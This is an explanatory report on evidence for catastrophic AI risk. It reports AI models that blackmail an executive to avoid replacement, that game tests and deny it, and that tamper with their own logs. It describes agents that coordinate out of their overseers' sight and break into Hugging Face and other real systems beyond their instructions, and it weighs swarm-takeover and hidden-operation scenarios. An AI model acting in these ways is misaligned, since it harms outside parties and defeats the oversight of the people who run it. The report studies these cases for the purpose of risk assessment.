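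The best-known early example is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The researchers invented a company and gave a model control of its email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Models from several developers blackmailed the executive. This behavior would be expected from instrumental convergence, but the researchers had written the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models they used are now obsolete.

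In another test from 2025, Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program that was too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

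The newest comparison of models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

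| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 1% and 60% is too large for that. Some developers have evidently learned to reduce cheating, at least on tasks like these. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

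Even a very low rate of cheating matters when people run a model many times. If a rate of 0.8% held for other work, 20,000 runs would include about 160 cases.

Models cheat more when the task itself is hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's July 2026 tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor can miss cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then took those actions anyway, so at least some of the cheating was not a misunderstanding of the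 rules.

### From the test to the world

A staged test can prove that a model will do something under certain conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model will do it elsewhere, because researchers choose conditions in which they expect it to misbehave.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can have a large effect on what a model does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to show its "ability" at chess, and Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but the result suggests that some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous instructions.

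Clear rules do not always prevent cheating, however. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

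It is less clear whether a model that cheats on a small task would also do something much worse. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that it would. The best support for this is a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high score on tests for cheating is therefore a reason to worry, but a low score doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer could train away the kinds of cheating that tests look for and leave others in place.

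Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test to them. Bad behaviour in a test still matters, even though nothing is at stake, because a model can mistake a real situation for a test and could then do real damage.

Reports from ordinary use avoid the artificiality of staged tests. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier rated 79% of these as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, so we can't calculate how often such behaviour occurs. The reports do show that it happens outside laboratories and that most of what people report does little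 harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names an internal research prototype, never intended for release, as the main cause of what followed.

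OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but that evening one of them set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. As the attack grew, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in. The attack faded on 12 July, after the runs of all its main coordinators had ended and the agents had found little that served their purpose.

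OpenAI did not know any of this at the time. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to find out whether the breach affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

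Amodei takes the incident very seriously but grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, and it has since introduced stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

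Strict safeguards against misuse can make defence harder if they block investigators as well as attackers. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out what had happened, the safeguards blocked them. They turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*.

### What the agents were after

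The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, although early news reports assumed that they wanted to steal them. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that the agents worked out a universal method of cheating within four hours. They mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

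OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. The company found that the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. It also found that agents behaved worst when a task seemed impossible and they had a lot of time and computing power to use on it.

Many agents recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did. Some showed restraint, including one that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks" but kept using its unauthorised access.

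The agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. The investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in about 7% of them, though the entries were all small and easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because they were trying to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but staff rely on the same records to find out what agents have done.

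These conclusions rest largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour, so the counts are better evidence than the account of motives. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week in July, and agreed that the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also used AI agents to sort through the transcripts. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as admitting that these assistants had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

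### Other incidents

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved online before the July attack. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes how agents took over a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki. They left about 18,000 posts, many of them swapping answers, under more than 3,700 names. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised messages. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public library of software.

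Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges that the models were misaligned even though their instructions were wrong, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less severe, which seems fair, since many of OpenAI's agents knew that their target was a real company.

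Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In separate tests by the AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the targets included "real people and organizations".

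With so many organisations affected, carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. But in most of these cases, someone had asked the model to hack something. An agent that attacks the wrong target during a hacking test oversteps its instructions less than one that starts hacking while doing a company's accounts. The incidents are strong evidence that developers need better isolation for dangerous tests, but weaker evidence about what agents will do in ordinary work.

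### A failed test or a warning?

The least alarming interpretation of the July attack is that it was a badly run experiment. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, weakened their safeguards, failed to isolate them and didn't notice for a week. The agents were pursuing a test score rather than power. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but the public discussion in September "absurd and irresponsible".

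This argument is mostly right about the causes. A statement quoted by Defense One says that running agents with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions reduces their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI built the prototype for internal research, so it was never going to run in that setup, and rules that apply only to released products would not have prevented the attack. The agents also did harm despite their modest aim, since they broke into a real company to pursue it. A similar security lapse may not be easy to avoid next time. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

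Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, takes a much darker view. Writing for herself and not for METR, she compared the July attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test or open an answer file. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. That operation could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. If the company meanwhile handed more and more of its work to AI, the hidden agents could gradually gain control of the company. Her six-month estimate is only for the ability to set up the operation.

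"More than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The agents did go much further than earlier ones in numbers, cooperation and ambition. But they did not show that they could hide from people who were looking for them or keep going once their runs had ended, and Cotra's scenario requires both. On hiding, she reasonably answers that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, so their failure to hide from people is weak evidence of how well they could have done it.

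Cotra also fears that there may be no such clear warning next time, because later agents could cover their tracks better. She could be right, but her forecast is hard to check because a year without incidents could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that agents had learned to hide it. Outside investigators with regular access to AI companies' records would have a better chance of finding out which.

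### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei's warning of September 2026, that a more capable swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months, is about damage outside the AI companies. He presented it as a worry and not a firm prediction. For the worry to come true, at least five things would have to happen:

1. Agents become able to break into most kinds of system, including well-defended ones.
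2. They take over machines faster than the owners can recover them.
3. They have computers to run on even after their developer tries to shut them down.
4. Defenders with AI of their own fail to stop them.
5. The more capable agents are still badly behaved, and their goal gives them a reason to spread so widely.

The Astra models' later success against Zero Energy strengthens the evidence for the first, but that was one network with no active defenders. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify points out that the internet is made up of very different networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to imagine. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replies that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global impact. Such an attack probably would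 have a global impact, but it still wouldn't reach the entire internet.

In a simple model of a botnet, each hijacked machine leads to one new hijacking a day when all the others are vulnerable, and owners recover a fifth of the hijacked machines each day. The botnet then levels off at 80% of all machines (1 − 0.2/1). If owners recover half of the hijacked machines each day, it levels off at 50%. Both figures assume that attackers can hijack a recovered machine again. If each recovery also repairs the flaw for good, the botnet eventually dies out unless attackers keep finding new flaws faster than owners repair the old ones.

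The third condition may be the weakest part of the scenario. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is simple. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, notes that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. A company that hosts the model can cut the agents off, and attackers who use an open-weight model must still pay for computing power. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack waned as their runs ended. A swarm might steal computing power from data centres, or leave behind simpler malicious software that works without AI. That software would last longer, but it would lack the adaptability that makes a swarm more dangerous than existing botnets.

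Amodei also says little about what defenders would do in the meantime. In July the victim announced the breach before the agents' developer knew of it, which suggests that a target can detect such an attack even when the developer's monitoring fails. A swarm spreading across the whole internet would be far more conspicuous, but it would also move much faster than a human attacker, so detection might come too late for many targets.

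Gray Swan's results suggest that misalignment can fall as ability grows, since OpenAI's newest models cheat least. But those scores cover only released models. The July attack came mainly from an internal prototype, and no public tracker covers internal prototypes. The reason a swarm would spread is also unclear. A swarm aiming for a better test score would gain little from controlling millions of home computers, and the July agents stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it was no longer useful. A swarm with a more open-ended goal might keep accumulating machines.

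Even if each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time if they were independent. They are not independent, because agents good enough to meet the first would also find it easier to meet the second and fourth, so the true figure could be higher. Greg Notch of the security company Expel finds the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that nobody has shown how to get "from the concept to reality".

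It is much easier to defend the weaker warning that swarms of agents could do serious damage without controlling the whole internet or surviving for more than a few days. Madduluri thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti says a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

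Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he is right. The strongest evidence before then would be a swarm that kept operating after its developer tried to shut it down.

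## The record of real attacks and outages

Nobody has yet started a pandemic on purpose or shut down the whole internet, but people have carried out smaller biological attacks and attacks on the internet. Those attacks show what limited the damage and which of those limits AI might remove.

### Biological attacks before AI

Biological terrorism is very rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that it makes up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks on record. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those 42 years, the American anthrax letters of 2001.

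The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most extensive attempt to use biological weapons of any group outside a government. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, mostly in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. Its chemical programme was much more successful, and the nerve gas it released on the subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

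The biological programme probably failed because the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks it would have failed anyway, because the cult would have struggled to grow a harmful strain, avoid infecting its own members and spread what it had made. The programme's head knew about viruses but lacked practical knowledge of bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". But Danzig thought trained people could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

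The cult's organisation added to its difficulties. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which drew on interviews with members, some of them on death row, found that the leaders did most of the important work themselves. This kept the work secret but shut out people with better skills, and the hierarchy gave power to people with poor judgement (main findings reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) adds that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is poorly suited to sound scientific judgement. Governments have had related problems. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concludes from the American, Soviet and South African programmes, as well as Aum's, that information and expertise are not enough without good management, and that secrecy makes it harder to share knowledge.

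AI could remove some of these obstacles. A group that consults a model doesn't have to recruit an expert who might go to the police, so it would find it easier to keep its plans secret. A model might also point out errors that nobody dares to mention to a cult leader. But an attacker has to overcome every obstacle, so removing one may not help much. Suppose there are four obstacles, and a group has a 20% chance of getting past each. Its overall chance is 0.16%. If AI raises one of these chances to 80%, the total is only 0.64%, but if AI raises all four to 50%, the total is about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether AI helps with one stage of the work or all of them.

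Aum's failures are less reassuring given how long its members kept trying, despite accidents. Danzig and his co-authors suggest treating failed attempts as a warning that a later one may succeed. The police had an early chance to stop the programme in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even careless policing had some effect. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

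The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 ill. In 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had planned and carried out the attack alone. *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by U.S. Attorney Jeffrey Taylor* (2008) states that Ivins had long worked on anthrax at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases and was one of a handful of scientists able to make material of that quality. He died before prosecutors charged him, so no jury heard the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes a scientific review that took no position on Ivins's guilt but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

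If investigators were right about Ivins, he already had the skill, the material and the laboratory that Aum lacked, and AI would have added little. His case is also a counterexample to Amodei's view that people able to commit such an attack rarely want to. Tighter laboratory security would do more against an attacker like him than a limit on AI. The death toll was low partly because anthrax rarely spreads between people, and a contagious pathogen could have killed far more. Even this small attack cost about $320 million to clean up, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012).

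### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Until 2026, the public evidence on AI and biological weapons came mostly from research and tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop such weapons. The company believes no other private company had published evidence of this kind.

| Work | What Claude contributed |
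|---|---|
| Funding application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful, planned for a military institute | A safety filter blocked the application, but Claude later helped to edit the project's research papers |
| Early planning of experiments on bird flu in mammals | Mostly clerical help, because the filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Funding application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
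| Design of molecules based on venoms, with medical aims | Substantial help, largely unblocked |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Substantial help, largely unblocked |

None of these cases involved a known plot. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. The same research could help produce vaccines or drugs. The company also says the cases are not evidence that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. It did not measure how much Claude helped the scientists, so the cases show only that they used it.

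All five cases involved trained people, several with links to states. They therefore have little bearing on the fear that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist. They are more relevant to secret state programmes, which already have laboratories and staff and might use AI to work faster. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

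The scientists tried to hide who they were, but this is a weak reason for suspicion because they worked in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Even a cancer researcher there would have to disguise where the request came from. A better reason is that one researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That isn't conclusive either, because scientists sometimes do this to protect unpublished work.

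Others described the findings in much stronger terms. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) says Anthropic admitted that "threat actors" used its models to try to develop bioweapons, though the company had admitted nothing so definite. The article says this reported admission added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of American AI.

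The disclosure is better evidence about safeguards. The filters worked on the subjects they were built for, and pushed at least one researcher towards weaker models. But the chikungunya application came through a commercial platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its operator regained access within days of being banned. The operator then set the platform to use other developers' more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. One company's caution may therefore just move risky work to a competitor. Rules for all developers would reduce that problem, though they couldn't control copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

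### Four network events compared

Attacks on networks are common enough to show a range of damage. The table compares three attacks and one accident.

| Event | Reach | Cost | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | About 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online | From $200 to over $53,000 at each site | Spread within hours; most sites were clear in two days |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Organisations in more than 60 countries | About $10 billion | Spread within hours; the shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall its systems |
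| CrowdStrike update failure, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | About $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | The faulty update was out for 78 minutes; 97% of affected systems were back within six days |
| AI-run espionage campaign, September 2025 | About 30 organisations, of which a few were breached | No published estimate | Anthropic investigated and closed the accounts over about ten days |

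Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm overloaded machines but destroyed nothing. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, found that with a few changes it could have caused widespread damage.

NotPetya, a data-destroying attack aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and it recovered as fast as it did partly by luck, because the only surviving copy of the data it needed to rebuild its network was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before NotPetya could reach it.

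The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that has deep access to its customers' computers, and a faulty update made those computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion, counting only Fortune 500 companies and excluding Microsoft. The data on the computers was intact, and technicians could repair most of the machines once they reached them. An attacker who sent a destructive update the same way could do far more lasting harm.

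The espionage campaign did the least visible damage of the four, but it was the first large case in which AI did most of the work. Anthropic reported the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that its model, Claude, carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

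By September 2026, Anthropic had found state services, criminals and lone individuals working in the same way. In one case, criminals used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of how common such attacks are. Most were thefts, and none caused an outage on the scale of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike failure.

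The number of computers hit is a poor guide to the damage. The Morris worm reached a tenth of the internet and was mainly a nuisance to researchers, whereas NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure affected much smaller shares of computers and cost billions, because businesses now depend on computers for almost everything. The hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei warns of would be at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya. Nothing on record comes close, but the same access could have allowed far more damage in the two costliest events. The Russian military aimed NotPetya mainly at one country, and the CrowdStrike failure was an accident.

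### Why the internet is hard to switch off

The internet has no central machine that an attacker could disable. It connects more than 100,000 networks and billions of devices, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compared with about 500 networks in 1988. Each network's owner decides how to exchange traffic with its neighbours. When a connection fails, the equipment on either side looks for another route. Differences in hardware and software also keep a single flaw from exposing every network.

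Many of the services people use are much more concentrated than the internet itself. A few companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the computers that other businesses run on. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in many countries for about 15 hours. A month later an error at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, made many of them unreachable for several hours. The internet itself kept working during both outages.

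A shared supplier can also repair a fault for all its customers at once. Amazon and Cloudflare have large teams of engineers who know their systems well, and they restored service within a day. The danger is greater if an attacker damages the tools those engineers use for repairs, or hits several suppliers together. Both are harder than causing a single outage, and neither has happened on a large scale. An attack that disabled two or three large suppliers for a week would leave most of the network running but could still be a disaster for hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so policy should not be based only on whether an attack could take down the whole internet.

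### More flaws than people can fix

By mid-November 2026, databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

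The share of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has stayed near 1.4%, while the total number of flaws has grown. If that share applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from at most about 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. The true figures may be higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may later exploit recently discovered flaws.

Attackers did not exploit almost 99% of the recorded flaws, so a lack of flaws was probably not their main constraint. Many flaws are minor or affect software that few people use, and attackers need time to turn a flaw into a working attack and then profit from the break-in. AI agents could do more of that work. A rise in the share of flaws exploited would suggest that AI agents had made attacks much easier, but the share has not risen so far.

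Defenders are repairing flaws more slowly than they find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% had a repair. That figure may understate how many flaws get fixed, because many reports were recent and some fixes may not have been recorded in the ledger. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that finding flaws faster is not enough.

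Microsoft can pay people to check and repair flaws, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings may not be able to handle 50 reports in a week. The offence-defence balance also depends on whether owners install each repair before attackers act. Paying maintainers and installing updates automatically would therefore help more than another tool for finding flaws. Early access to new models would also help defenders more if maintainers could keep up with the reports.

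### What the absence of a catastrophe can prove

None of the feared disasters has happened, as people who doubt the case for restriction often point out, but for rare events this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier illustration of biological risk, the expected number of successful attacks was 0.0003 a year with few capable people and 0.03 a year with many. The chance of no such attack in the 42 years from 1975 to 2016 is about 99% at the lower rate and still 28% at the higher rate (*e*^(−0.03 × 42)). A record with no attacks is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

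Failed attempts provide more evidence than successful ones because there should be more of them. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the higher rate implies about 13 attempts in those 42 years. The record contains Aum's programme and the anthrax letters, and neither used a pathogen that could have caused a pandemic. The scarcity of known attempts is a much stronger reason to think the rate was low before AI, unless many attempts went unnoticed, as Aum's did for years.

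This record can't be used to predict how often attacks will happen once more people are able to carry them out. The people behind almost all recorded attacks had nothing like the models of 2026. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face had a developer who could end their runs. A few months without an attack after a new kind of model appears provide very little evidence, since even at the higher rate there is a 97% chance of a year without a successful biological attack.

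The record of losses from network attacks has a similar weakness, although it contains far more events. A few events such as NotPetya account for a large part of the total damage, so an average over a decade without such an event would be much too low.

The weakness of the record doesn't show that the higher rate is true. If AI is going to produce many new attackers, we should also expect more failed attempts before the first success, and police and AI companies could look for them. None of Anthropic's five biological cases involves a novice trying to make a weapon. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and a careful novice might choose an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

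## Surveys, forecasts and open letters

No one can calculate the chance of an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control from past cases, so researchers have asked AI scientists, biologists and people with good forecasting records to estimate it. Their answers vary enormously, partly because they were asked different questions.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey dates from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), most of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time limit:

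| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the probability of a disaster from loss of control should be no higher than the probability of one from AI overall. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and found the same gap in 2022. A disaster probably seems more likely to people when the question tells them how it would happen.

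The typical researcher in this survey gave a chance of one in twenty, but the average was about one in six because a minority gave very high numbers. Two people can therefore honestly quote very different figures from the same survey.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. The AI researchers' 5% is not a measurement either, though their estimates probably depend less on wording than the graduates' did.

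Who responds matters too. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried ones may have been keener to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that people underestimate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings. The problem can be worse in a much more selective sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the first question among people who had chosen to attend a public talk at Harvard about existential risk from AI.

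It isn't obvious whose opinion should count most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers were divided on how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion has probably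 moved, but the two results don't show by how much, because "frontier AI" is narrower than AI progress in general.

### A forecast for pandemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then revised the estimate for various imagined developments. The last column below shows the ten-year risk if each yearly risk stayed constant.

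| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA-order screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers, which is reassuring because the two groups have different training. But the order of the middle rows is odd. An AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus is surely more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, yet the median expert gave the virus-making AI a slightly lower risk. The experts seem to have had a general sense that capable AI would multiply the risk by four or five, without much idea of which capability would do it.

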